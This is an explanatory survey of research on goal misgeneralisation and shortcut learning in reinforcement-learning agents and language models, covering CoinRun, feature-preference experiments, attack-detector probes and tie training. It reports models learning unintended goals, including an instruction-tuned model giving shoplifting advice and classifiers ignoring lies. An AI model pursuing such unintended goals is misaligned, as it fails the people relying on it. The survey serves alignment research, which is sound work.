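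In mazes with a plain black background, agents split about evenly between red and green lines, even though they differed only in their random seeds. An agent's choice between those lines explained 56% of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line, so something else must matter too. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests it had learned something about shape. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

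An experiment with one agent would have missed all of this. Small preferences would also have been easy to overinterpret, because agents sometimes step on one object on the way to another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often this happens using an invisible object, which the agent stepped on about 20% of the time. In their mazes, choosing an object first in 80% of trials was therefore the strongest preference one could expect.

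### When the wrong goal is only useful for a while

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent collected keys and used each one to open a chest, but only opening chests earned a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen.

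Unlike the coin's location, collecting keys was never a perfect substitute for the intended goal, because an agent that collected keys but opened no chests would have earned no reward. But an agent needs a key before it can open a chest, and it has more chances to collect keys than to earn rewards, which may have made collecting keys easier to learn.

Shah and colleagues produced a similar result by running the agent for longer, without changing the number of objects. Their agent earned a point for each apple and lost one each time a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, each of which destroyed one monster. They trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always around in the first 25 steps, so shields are useful then, but later the agent has often destroyed all the monsters, which makes shields worthless.

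In 200-step tests, agents trained on short episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on long ones. The long-episode agents serve as the comparison here, but they resemble the restricted model less closely than the CoinRun agents with random coins do, because shields were still useful at the start of their episodes and they had trained on exactly the situation in the test. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to the long-episode agents. The short-episode agents did eat apples once the monsters were gone, but fewer than they should have.

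Shah and colleagues' other contrasting case involves no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten sample dialogues. In each, the computer evaluated an expression with two unknowns, such as *x* + *y* − 3, after asking the user for the value of each unknown. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had no unknowns, it asked needless questions. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6", it answered 8.

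Gopher could clearly do the arithmetic, and the prompt told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. Shah and colleagues describe its unintended goal as asking at least one question before answering. This counts as a goal under their definition, which requires only that a goal fit the behaviour, but a rule like "the first reply is a question" describes the dialogues just as well. Gopher resembles a device that follows such a rule more than an agent that tries to ask questions by any available means.

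Their case from InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences, is doubtful for a different reason. The model gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It might have learned to be informative on harmless questions and then done the same on harmful ones. But its raters were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they may have rewarded such advice. In that case the feedback was wrong, and the model generalised from it correctly. Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

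### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Moving the coin works if the designers suspect that location is the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a method that doesn't require designers to know the unintended goal in advance. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the unintended goal perfectly and still fall short on the intended one. A maze with cheese in the usual corner isn't distinguishing, but most other mazes are.

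Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose a share α of these levels are distinguishing, and the reward on each level is between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the unintended goal loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average is within α of the best possible. If training only guarantees an average within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, this agent is an acceptable outcome. Goal misgeneralisation is therefore possible, though not necessarily likely.

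The alternative is to minimise *regret*, which is the best possible reward on a level minus the reward the agent gets. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, its regret is high wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on more of these mazes until it learns to go to the cheese.

In theory this solves the problem. An agent that can see which level it is in could have zero regret on every level. If training brings regret within ε of zero even on the worst levels the adversary can find, the agent's regret is at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mix of levels in deployment. This guarantee follows almost directly from what the method minimises, so the difficulty is getting close to that minimum.

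Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid games. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the unintended goal was to reach the dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained some agents without any distinguishing levels and others only on them. The agents trained only on distinguishing levels correspond to the restricted model, and their reward is a benchmark for how well an agent can do on the test levels, some of which are impossible.

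With ordinary training, agents learned the true goal only when levels that distinguish the two goals made up about 10% of the total in the corner and keys games, or about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. In the corner game, every version of the adversary lowered the required share to 1% or less.

These versions differed in how they found levels and how they estimated regret. A simple adversary stored randomly generated levels with high regret. A better one also made small random edits to stored levels to produce more like them. Calculating regret requires the best possible reward on each level, which both adversaries either estimated as the highest reward the agent had achieved there or computed exactly with a separate algorithm. The adversary with edits and exact solutions worked in all three games even when only 0.001% of the original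 levels were distinguishing, the smallest nonzero share the researchers tried.

Exact solutions won't be available for most real tasks, and without them the same adversary did worse than ordinary training in the keys game. When chests are rare, an agent seldom earns a high reward by luck. The best reward so far is low, so the regret looks small and the adversary passes over the levels the agent most needs.

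An adversary also can't select distinguishing levels that never appear. In the main experiments, edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could do this, the method was able to prevent goal misgeneralisation even when there were no distinguishing levels at the start. All of these results assume that the designers can train the agent on distinguishing levels once they find them, and that the reward in those levels is correct.

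### "Move right" or "move to the wall"?

During training in CoinRun, the coin was always beside the wall at the end of the level. An agent that later runs past the coin isn't pursuing it, but several other goals may fit what the agent does. It could have learned to move right or to go to that wall, and in ordinary levels both goals lead to the same place.

To distinguish the goal of reaching the end wall from the goal of moving right, Langosco and colleagues built levels where the agent could pass through the wall. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it to the right every time.

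They also examined the *critic*, the part of the network that estimates how much reward will follow. Training uses these estimates to evaluate the choices of the *actor*, the part that chooses actions. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just left of the wall.

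So the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin. This made no difference in training, because moving right always led to both the wall and the coin. After training, the critic plays no part in choosing actions, so the actor and critic can disagree in a new situation. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

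The permeable wall ruled out one explanation but left at least two. The agent might have been trying to reach the far edge of the map, or it might have had no destination and just followed a rule to press right and jump when something was in the way. Langosco and colleagues did not calculate the agent and device probabilities for CoinRun, where it would have been most useful to know whether "move right" was a goal or a reflex.

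### What behaviour cannot settle

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a training environment as *ambiguous* between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. Two goals *substantially diverge* if, under some other distribution, every policy that is best for the unintended goal is very bad for the intended one. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent is optimal for the intended goal on all the training distributions, but on new ones is optimal for a different goal and very bad for the intended one.

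They prove that if the environment is ambiguous between two goals that substantially diverge, and training could produce any agent that is optimal in training, then it could produce one that misgeneralises. The proof is almost immediate, because such an agent is among those optimal in training. So perfect behaviour in training is no evidence for one of the goals over the other. Behaviour in further tests can rule a goal out, as it did in the permeable wall test, but the remaining goals may still predict the same behaviour in every test so far.

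Not all of the experiments meet the condition that both goals earn the same training reward. CoinRun meets it when the coin is always at the end of the level, but not when the coin is placed randomly in 2% of training levels. Keys and chests doesn't meet it either, because an agent that collected keys and never opened a chest would be far from optimal. In cases like these the reward favours the intended goal, and the question is whether the difference in reward leads the agent to learn that goal.

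Friedl and colleagues are mainly concerned with a case that more training levels might not fix. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an AI system trains to predict the labels. If all the labels are right, the system may learn either to judge whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These rules give different answers only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice. The engineer mislabels that code, so adding it to the training data would reward the wrong rule. An adversary that selected for high regret would make this worse by choosing the examples on which the engineer's mistakes penalised correct answers.

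The proof also assumes that training has no bias towards any of the agents it could produce. Real training is biased, and its biases may be predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained many of them on another object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

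To see whether these choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. The difference between two objects' scores predicted how often the agent would choose one over the other. No set of scores can fit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents had fairly stable rankings of these objects, even though training had never required them to have any.

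The rankings depended on each agent's training history. Agents stayed attracted to features of their first goal object after training on another one. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what one would expect from the yellow gem result. Brown and Young built a model with 57 adjustable numbers that predicted an agent's choices from the sequence of objects it had trained on. When they fitted the model only to agents with one training goal, it could predict the preferences of agents with two.

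But they trained each agent with a single random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that the seed alone can reverse an agent's preference. They also used one type of network and one kind of maze. And an agent can rank objects consistently without having much of a goal. The ranking could come from how strongly its network responds to each shape and colour, with the agent heading for whatever produces the strongest response.

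## Which feature do language models follow when two features agree in training?

Scores like those Brown and Young gave to objects can also describe which features a language model tends to follow when it sorts text into two classes. Researchers calculated these scores by training the model on texts where two features always agreed, then testing it on texts where they disagreed.

### Spanish code and English prose

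Suppose a team trains a classifier to tell code from prose, but all the code examples are in Spanish and all the prose is in English. The classifier could learn to recognise either code or Spanish. The team can find out which it learned only by testing it on the combinations missing from training, English code and Spanish prose.

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | training, label X | test only |
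| **English** | test only | training, label Y |

Researchers trained a language model to answer X for Spanish code and Y for English prose, so it could classify the training data either by language or by whether the text was code. A model that classifies by language answers X for Spanish prose and Y for English code, while one that classifies by whether the text is code does the opposite. The trained model classified by language.

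The researchers repeated the experiment with 37 features. Some were marks or formatting, such as a planted word or text all in capitals. Others were matters of style, such as confident or hedged wording, or of content, such as whether the passage made false claims or gave harmful advice. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 were workable. The researchers trained on each pair in both directions (for example, Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 comparisons. One language model wrote most of the passages, covering the same topics in both classes, and another checked that the passages had the right features.

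The main model was Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers trained classifiers from it in two ways. In *fine-tuning*, they adjusted all the model's weights so that it would answer X or Y correctly. For a *probe*, they left the model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its internal activations, averaged over the passage. Both features gave the correct answer on every training example, so they were equally predictive, and only something like availability could make a classifier favour one over the other.

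### One strength per feature

The researchers measured each preference in log-odds. If a classifier gives X 20 times the probability of Y, the log-odds are ln 20, or about 3.0 *nats*. Each extra nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. To compare language with code, they averaged the log-odds of the answer that fits the language across the two test cells. A classifier that labelled Spanish prose X at 3 nats and English code Y at 5 nats would have a margin of 4 nats for language. A negative margin would mean that the classifier followed code rather than language.

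They then looked for a single strength *s* for each feature such that

margin of A over B ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B).

Chess ratings work similarly. For example, if language had a strength of 9 and code a strength of 3, the predicted margin would be 6 nats, or odds of about 400 to 1 in favour of language.

To test this, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the remaining pairs and predicted the winner of the omitted pair. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes, compared with 50% by chance. Differences in passage length predicted only 53% of winners.

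So 37 numbers, one strength for each feature, describe most of the results. They can't be used to predict results for a 38th feature until someone runs a few contests with it, because each strength comes from that feature's own contests.

### Why lying is a weak feature

Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features, and both affect nearly every word of a passage. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. If a team trained a lie detector on examples where the lies were also more emotional, it would probably detect emotion instead.

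Making the lies more blatant did little to make models classify by truth rather than tone. One classifier, trained on emotional lies and unemotional truths, was tested on a flat-toned passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that clockwork engines beneath the Atlantic cause the tides. It classified the passage as true by a margin of 5.6 nats. On average, exaggerating the feature that a model hadn't followed moved fine-tuned models towards that feature by 3.7 nats and probes by only 0.22. This reversed the result in 58% of the closest fine-tuning cases but not in the decisive ones, which had margins of 10 to 30 nats.

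Qwen3-1.7B may be too small to know the facts needed to recognise many lies. That can't be the whole explanation, because some lies, such as the one about clockwork engines, take little knowledge to doubt. The experiments also lacked a restricted model, trained on truths and lies that were equally emotional, which would have shown how well Qwen3-1.7B can learn to detect lies when no easier feature is available. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the model ignores a weak feature or can barely detect it.

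### Why probes and fine-tuned models disagree

For probes, a little algebra explains why one number per feature is nearly enough. Measure activations from the midpoint between the two classes, and suppose that feature A shifts them by a vector **a** when present and −**a** when absent. Feature B does the same with **b**. The two training classes then have their centres at **a** + **b** and −**a** − **b**, and a simple probe scores a passage by how far it lies in the direction **a** + **b**. A conflict example with A but not B lies at **a** − **b**, so its score is proportional to

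(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**) = |**a**|² − |**b**|².

The probe follows whichever feature shifts the activations more, and its margin is the difference between a number for feature A and a number for feature B. Features don't combine this simply in real activations, but the size of a feature's shift predicted its strength in probes well.

It predicted strength in fine-tuned models much less well, with a rank correlation of only 0.63 between the two sets of strengths. Planted marks were far stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the activations would suggest. A single odd string hardly changes an average over a whole passage, but a fine-tuned model may learn to detect it. The researchers could not determine the cause.

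The algebra also implies that the direction of the correlation shouldn't matter to a probe, because replacing **b** with −**b** gives the same result, and in practice it hardly ever did. In fine-tuning, however, it sometimes mattered a great deal. A model trained to tell confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but a model trained to tell confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. Reversing the correlation between sycophancy and hedging also changed which one the model learned. These cases can't be described by giving each feature a single strength. They usually involved features with related activations, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict them.

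In about 40% of the fine-tuning runs where the two features were nearly tied, the model gave the same answer to almost every input and so used neither feature. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model followed, much as changing the random seed did for agents choosing between red and green lines.

### Naming the intended feature

A team that knows which feature it wants the model to follow can say so in the prompt. The researchers told the model, for example, to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. With fine-tuning, naming a feature made the model follow it more often in the large majority of cases, including most of those where the model had favoured the other feature. The model followed some of the strongest features less often when they were named, perhaps because there was little room for an increase.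 Inoculation prompting is a related method that names an unwanted behaviour during training.

Probe results barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed it. The instruction seems to have changed how the model answered but not how it represented the text.

The researchers repeated the tests of the safety-related features on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. All of these features became stronger in fine-tuning, but only harmfulness gained a lot, and most of them still ranked low. Naming the feature in the prompt now worked well for all of them, even lying. The larger model could evidently detect lies well enough to learn the task, but it still tended to learn something else unless the prompt named the feature.

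*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) also found that increasing a model's size doesn't by itself remove accidental correlations. It compared the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3, an open language model, all fine-tuned on the same examples. All three learned, for example, to give shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest version learned such patterns most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

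### Adding a third combination

The researchers also tried filling in part of the table. If the intended feature is code, they can add English code labelled X to the training data, so that language alone no longer predicts the label. But a model could still answer X whenever a passage is in Spanish or contains code, and it would be wrong only on Spanish prose, which isn't in the training data.

Adding the third combination moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature, usually by 10 to 20 nats, and the model generalised correctly to the fourth combination in 69% of cases. The model tended to fail when the shortcut was stronger than the intended feature by more than about 12.7 nats, and most of those failures involved features such as lying, which matter most for safety.

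A separate test used smaller numbers of examples in which the two features conflict. The effect depended on the number of these examples, not their share of the data. If that holds more widely, a percentage that is enough in one training set may be too low in a smaller one.

### From labels to behaviour

Labelling an input X or Y is quite different from pursuing a goal, but models favoured the same features when the researchers trained them to behave differently in the two classes, for instance by replying cheerfully to one and gloomily to the other. On conflict examples, the behaviour followed the same feature as the classifier's labels in every pair where one feature was clearly stronger. Training on preferences between replies also favoured the same features. A model trained to refuse only one class of request could therefore learn to refuse based on an accidental property of those requests.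 These checks used an earlier set of 21 features, and none involved an agent pursuing a goal over many steps.

People designed the experiments, but AI tools ran most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. They worried most about the passages, which AI models wrote and labelled and the researchers only spot-checked. The ranking held up fairly well in models from two other developers, which is evidence that it isn't peculiar to one model, but faulty passages could produce the same error in every model.

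### Hints before a question

Two other projects include a restricted model, so they can also measure how much the shortcut harms performance. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to answer questions that require several facts. They used the COCONUT method, in which a model feeds its internal state back into itself instead of writing out its reasoning.

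In one version of the training data, each question followed a passage that hinted at the right answer without stating it. The other version had no hints, so the model trained on it serves as the restricted model.

| Test questions | Trained with hints | Trained without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Hint favours the right answer | nearly 100% | just over 60% |
| No hint | 13% | just over 60% |
| Hint favours a wrong answer | nearly 0% | just over 60% |

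The hints improved performance in training by almost 40 points. In deployment, performance was close to 50 points worse when the hints disappeared and about 60 points worse when they were misleading. The model trained with hints did not switch to answering the question by itself, although the same model could learn to do that when it had to.

In their other experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a weaker shortcut. They arranged multiple-choice training questions so that about 75% of the correct answers were option C, then tested the model on questions with evenly distributed answers. About 70% of its mistakes were choices of C, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on the original answers and the 25% expected if mistakes were spread randomly over four options. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, so, as in the film-review experiments, it would have revealed little about the shortcut.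 The small drop suggests that the model mostly chose C when it didn't know the answer.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reliance on hints to COCONUT. After the first pass through the data, when the model was still writing out its reasoning, misleading hints accounted for about 20% of its errors. From the second pass on, as hidden reasoning replaced the written steps, misleading hints accounted for nearly all of its errors. But the model had also had more training by then, which could also explain the increase. Separating the two explanations would require training a model for just as long while it kept writing out its reasoning.

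### Shortcuts in a written calculation

Written reasoning can also contain shortcuts. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to evaluate arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. A full model had access to every earlier step of the calculation. A restricted model solved each sub-calculation separately and passed on only the result, so it had no access to the steps inside the others.

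In one set-up, an inner calculation produced a digit *z*. The model then had to raise *z* to the fourth power and add another number. During training, the researchers chose the added number so that the answer was always *z*. If *z* was 3, for example, then 3⁴ = 81, the last digit was 1, and the model had to add 2. The full model could skip the last steps and copy the 3. The restricted model saw only the 1 and the 2, and the 1 could also have come from a *z* of 1, 7 or 9. In the test, the added number was random. If it was 5, the right answer was 6, and an answer of 3 meant that the model had copied *z*.

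Yang and colleagues built six shortcuts of this kind and tested each on 300 expressions.

| What matched the answer in training | Restricted model in deployment | Full model in deployment | Full model's answers that followed the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier result | 87.3% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
| A number in a discarded step | 86.0% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| Sum of the first three inner results | 95.7% | 10.3% | 88.0% |
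| Sum of the last three inner results | 99.7% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
| Sum of the positions of the zeros | 97.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% |
| Whether the answer's position was odd or even | 99.7% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

The shortcut lowered the full model's accuracy in deployment by 80 to 99 points. In five of the six cases, it raised accuracy in training by at most 0.3 points, because the restricted model was also almost always right there. In the sixth case, the discarded number, it raised training accuracy by 9.4 points. Li's classifier switched to the shortcut because the shortcut made it more accurate, but the gains in the other five cases here are too small for that explanation.

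Yang and colleagues explain the result by the length of the rules. Suppose a learner picks the shortest rule that fits the training data, and some rule that reads the whole calculation is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the current part. The shorter rule must then get at least one familiar sub-calculation wrong when that sub-calculation appears alone. If it got them all right, it would be a fitting rule that needed only the current part, but all such rules are assumed to be longer. The argument is sound, but real training only approximates a search for the shortest rule.

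Besides limiting access to the shortcut, context isolation gave the restricted model shorter inputs and many training examples from each expression. In a separate test with no planted shortcut, the full model's accuracy dropped to 24.5% on calculations 1.25 to 1.5 times the maximum training length, while the restricted model scored 99.3%. A cleaner control would be a model that also reads the whole calculation but trains on data in which the shortcut is random. Even so, length can't explain why so many of the full model's wrong answers matched the planted shortcut. These models had only about 11 million parameters and weren't trained on ordinary text, so they resemble language models mainly in their architecture.

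### When more contamination makes little difference

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to adapt a language model to its users after its initial training on text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains it on individual answers marked as good or bad.

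The researchers planted a pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data, for example by making correct answers contain an irrelevant date. With nine datasets, three sizes of Llama and three methods, they trained 162 models. These are some of the average accuracies across the three sizes, with 10% contamination first and 90% second:

| Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic answers all between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
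| Answers to questions about a document contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Right answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

Accuracy fell in 12 of the 27 combinations of dataset and method, rose in 13 and stayed the same in two. Some of the changes were tiny, and two of the datasets were so hard that most models scored close to zero at both levels, leaving little room for accuracy to fall.

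The largest fall, of 35.7 points, doesn't really involve a shortcut feature. A model trained on data where "no answer" is the right response to 90% of questions may learn to give it often, without relying on any property of the question. SFT also trains only on the good answers, so the model can learn to include dates but not that a date distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are more robust in arithmetic and SFT is better at questions about documents. Their training settings make this hard to judge. They trained for three epochs with SFT but only one with DPO and KTO, which also had much lower learning rates, so SFT probably changed the models more. Even their least contaminated data contained the pattern in 10% of examples, so comparing 10% with 90% measures the effect of making the pattern more common, not the effect of having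 it at all.

### Attack detectors that may recognise the dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) examined shortcuts that nobody had planted, in probes that detect malicious prompts, including requests for harmful content and hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. Fomin combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so a prompt's source often gave away its label, as the hospital did for pneumonia. A separate classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time.

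With a random split, a probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin instead held out each dataset in turn and trained the probe on the others, the AUC on the held-out data fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Results for individual datasets varied widely. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in one held-out dataset, while a probe on a smaller Qwen model caught none of them.

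Part of the fall may come from the way Fomin calculated the second AUC. It pools scores from a different probe for each held-out dataset, and a score that means "probably malicious" from one probe may not mean the same from another. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, in one case from 94.5% on new examples from a dataset used in training to 69.1% when that dataset was held out. (The two figures come from different samples.)

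The fall also can't measure how much harm shortcuts do, because holding out a dataset removes clues about its source but can also remove the only examples of a particular kind of attack. Even a probe with no shortcuts might do worse on attacks unlike any in its training data.

Fomin looked for shortcuts by checking which of the probe's features lost most of their weight, or changed sign, when one dataset was left out of training. By this test, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts, but the share ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the cut-off. Removing those 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

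A restricted model would have to detect malicious prompts without using information about where they came from. Fomin tried to approximate one by removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Overall accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of attacks and fell by 34.4 on another. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so removing the shortcut also removes part of the intended feature.

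## If a change in training closes the gap, has the model learnt the intended objective?

Researchers can also change how a model trains and see whether the gap between training and deployment shrinks. If it does, the model may have started to rely on the intended feature, but the gap can shrink for other reasons.

### Averaging networks that have not changed

In a simple example from Hidayat, with eight backgrounds per digit, averaging the predictions of eight small networks raised accuracy on shuffled backgrounds from 71.3% to 88.4%. A network trained on digits without backgrounds scored about 94%. Averaging therefore closed about three quarters of the gap, although none of the eight networks had learned anything new.

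Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes, because those that identify a digit correctly can outweigh those that follow its background. With four backgrounds per digit, most of the networks followed the background together, and averaging raised accuracy only from 37.5% to 42.1%. With 32 or more backgrounds, a single network already scored above 91%, which left little to gain. The gain also depended on the loss function. These networks were trained on squared error, and when Hidayat used cross-entropy instead, the usual loss for classifiers, the largest gain at any number of backgrounds was 5.3 points.

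### Does the model lack the feature or ignore it?

A classifier that fails on conflict examples may never have learned to detect the intended feature, or it may detect the feature but give it too little weight. Retraining only the last layer can help distinguish these cases. This layer scores each class by taking a weighted sum of the activity in the layer before it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposes freezing the rest of the network and retraining this layer on a small balanced dataset, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

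Suppose a bird classifier relies on the background, and only its last layer is retrained while the others stay frozen. If the classifier becomes accurate on images where the bird and background conflict, the frozen layers must already have carried usable information about the bird. If it doesn't, that information may be missing, or it may be in a form that the last layer's weighted sum can't use. Retraining the last layer of an untrained network is a useful control, because Hermann and Lampinen could read colour and shape even from untrained networks.

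The larger language model is another example of a model that could use a feature but tended not to, since it learned to classify by truth once the prompt mentioned lying.

"Sufficient" in the 2022 title is too strong as a general claim. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can raise accuracy on the worst-performing group, but that the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. One possible explanation is that the same hidden units respond to both the intended feature and the shortcut, so the last layer can't reweight one without the other.

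### Why preference training can give a shortcut weight

Retraining on balanced data requires someone to know what the shortcut is, but *tie training*, a method for language models, may not. It is meant to correct a problem with training on annotators' preferences between pairs of replies. Preference training can use direct preference optimisation (DPO) or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses the pairs to train a reward model that then scores the language model's replies.

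Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, claim that both methods make AI systems care about every feature that correlates with true value in training, even if every preference is correct and the data are unlimited. The proof is in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026), and it covers a simplified case. A reply has a fixed list of features, and its score is a weighted sum of them. Annotators' preferences depend only on the intended features. Let Δφ be the winner's features minus the loser's, and θ the change that training makes to the weights. The DPO loss on a pair is

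−log σ(βθ·Δφ), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

and β controls how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. If βθ·Δφ is much smaller than 1 for nearly all pairs, the best weights approximately satisfy

Σθ = (2/β)μ.

Here μ is the average of Δφ, and Σ is a table of the average product of the differences for each pair of features. The theorem implies that the shortcut generically gets some weight if winners have more or less of it than losers on average, or if its differences are correlated with those of the intended feature. "Generically" allows for special cases where the two effects cancel. More data of the same kind improves the estimates of μ and Σ but doesn't change their true values, so it doesn't remove the weight.

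Suppose that the intended feature is quality and the shortcut is length. The better reply always wins, by one unit of quality in half the pairs and three units in the other half. It is one unit longer than the loser in 80% of pairs and one unit shorter in 20%, whatever the difference in quality. If *a* is the weight on quality, *b* is the weight on length and β = 2, the equations are

5*a* + 1.2*b* = 2
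1.2*a* + *b* = 0.6

and the solution is *a* = 0.360 and *b* = 0.169. Length gets weight even though quality alone would pick every winner.

This happens because the same equations describe a least-squares fit in which every winner should beat the loser by exactly one point. With quality alone, the best weight is 0.4, which gives the winners leads of 0.4 and 1.2 points. Winners are usually longer, so some weight on length helps make up the shortfall in the close pairs. If every winner were better by the same amount, quality alone would fit perfectly and length would get no weight.

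The model ranks every training pair correctly. But if one reply in deployment is one unit worse and three units longer than another, its length adds 0.506 to its relative score and its lower quality subtracts only 0.360, so the model ranks the worse reply higher.

The claim about unlimited data needs two qualifications. First, βθ·Δφ reaches 2.5 in this example, so the approximation is poor, and the numbers illustrate the formula and are not predictions of what DPO would do. With the exact loss, the weight on quality would keep growing and length's share of the total would slowly shrink, as in the noiseless case of statistical skew. Second, if annotators' choices were noisy but depended only on the intended features, with probabilities given by the same logistic rule that DPO fits, then the exact loss with unlimited data would recover their rule, including a weight of zero on length. The theorem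 therefore matters for preferences that depart from this rule, as real ones probably do.

### What ties add

A tie is a pair of replies that are equally good but differ in some shortcut. Tie training adds such pairs to the ordinary data and picks the "winner" at random. If the model prefers one reply by a margin *m* = βθ·Δφ, its average loss over the two possible labels is

½[−log σ(*m*) − log σ(−*m*)].

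This is 0.69 when *m* is 0 and 1.13 when *m* is 2, so training pushes the model towards indifference. Because the replies have the same quality, the model can only become indifferent by giving length less weight.

In the example, adding one tie per ordinary pair, with a length difference of one unit in each tie, changes the second equation to 1.2*a* + 2*b* = 0.6. With three ties per pair, it becomes 1.2*a* + 4*b* = 0.6.

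| Ties per ordinary pair | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Extra length that outweighs one unit of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.360 | 0.169 | 2.1 units |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.070 | 5.5 units |
| 3 | 0.392 | 0.032 | 12.1 units |

Training only on ties would eliminate the weight on length, but the model would never learn that quality is good. Moya and colleagues prove that mixing ties with other training data shrinks the shortcut's weight, given a further technical assumption about stability.

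Annotators must judge quality correctly, but they don't have to identify the shortcut, as long as some of the tied replies happen to differ in it. If they call two replies a tie because they missed an error in one, training on that tie teaches the model to ignore the error.

### How well ties work

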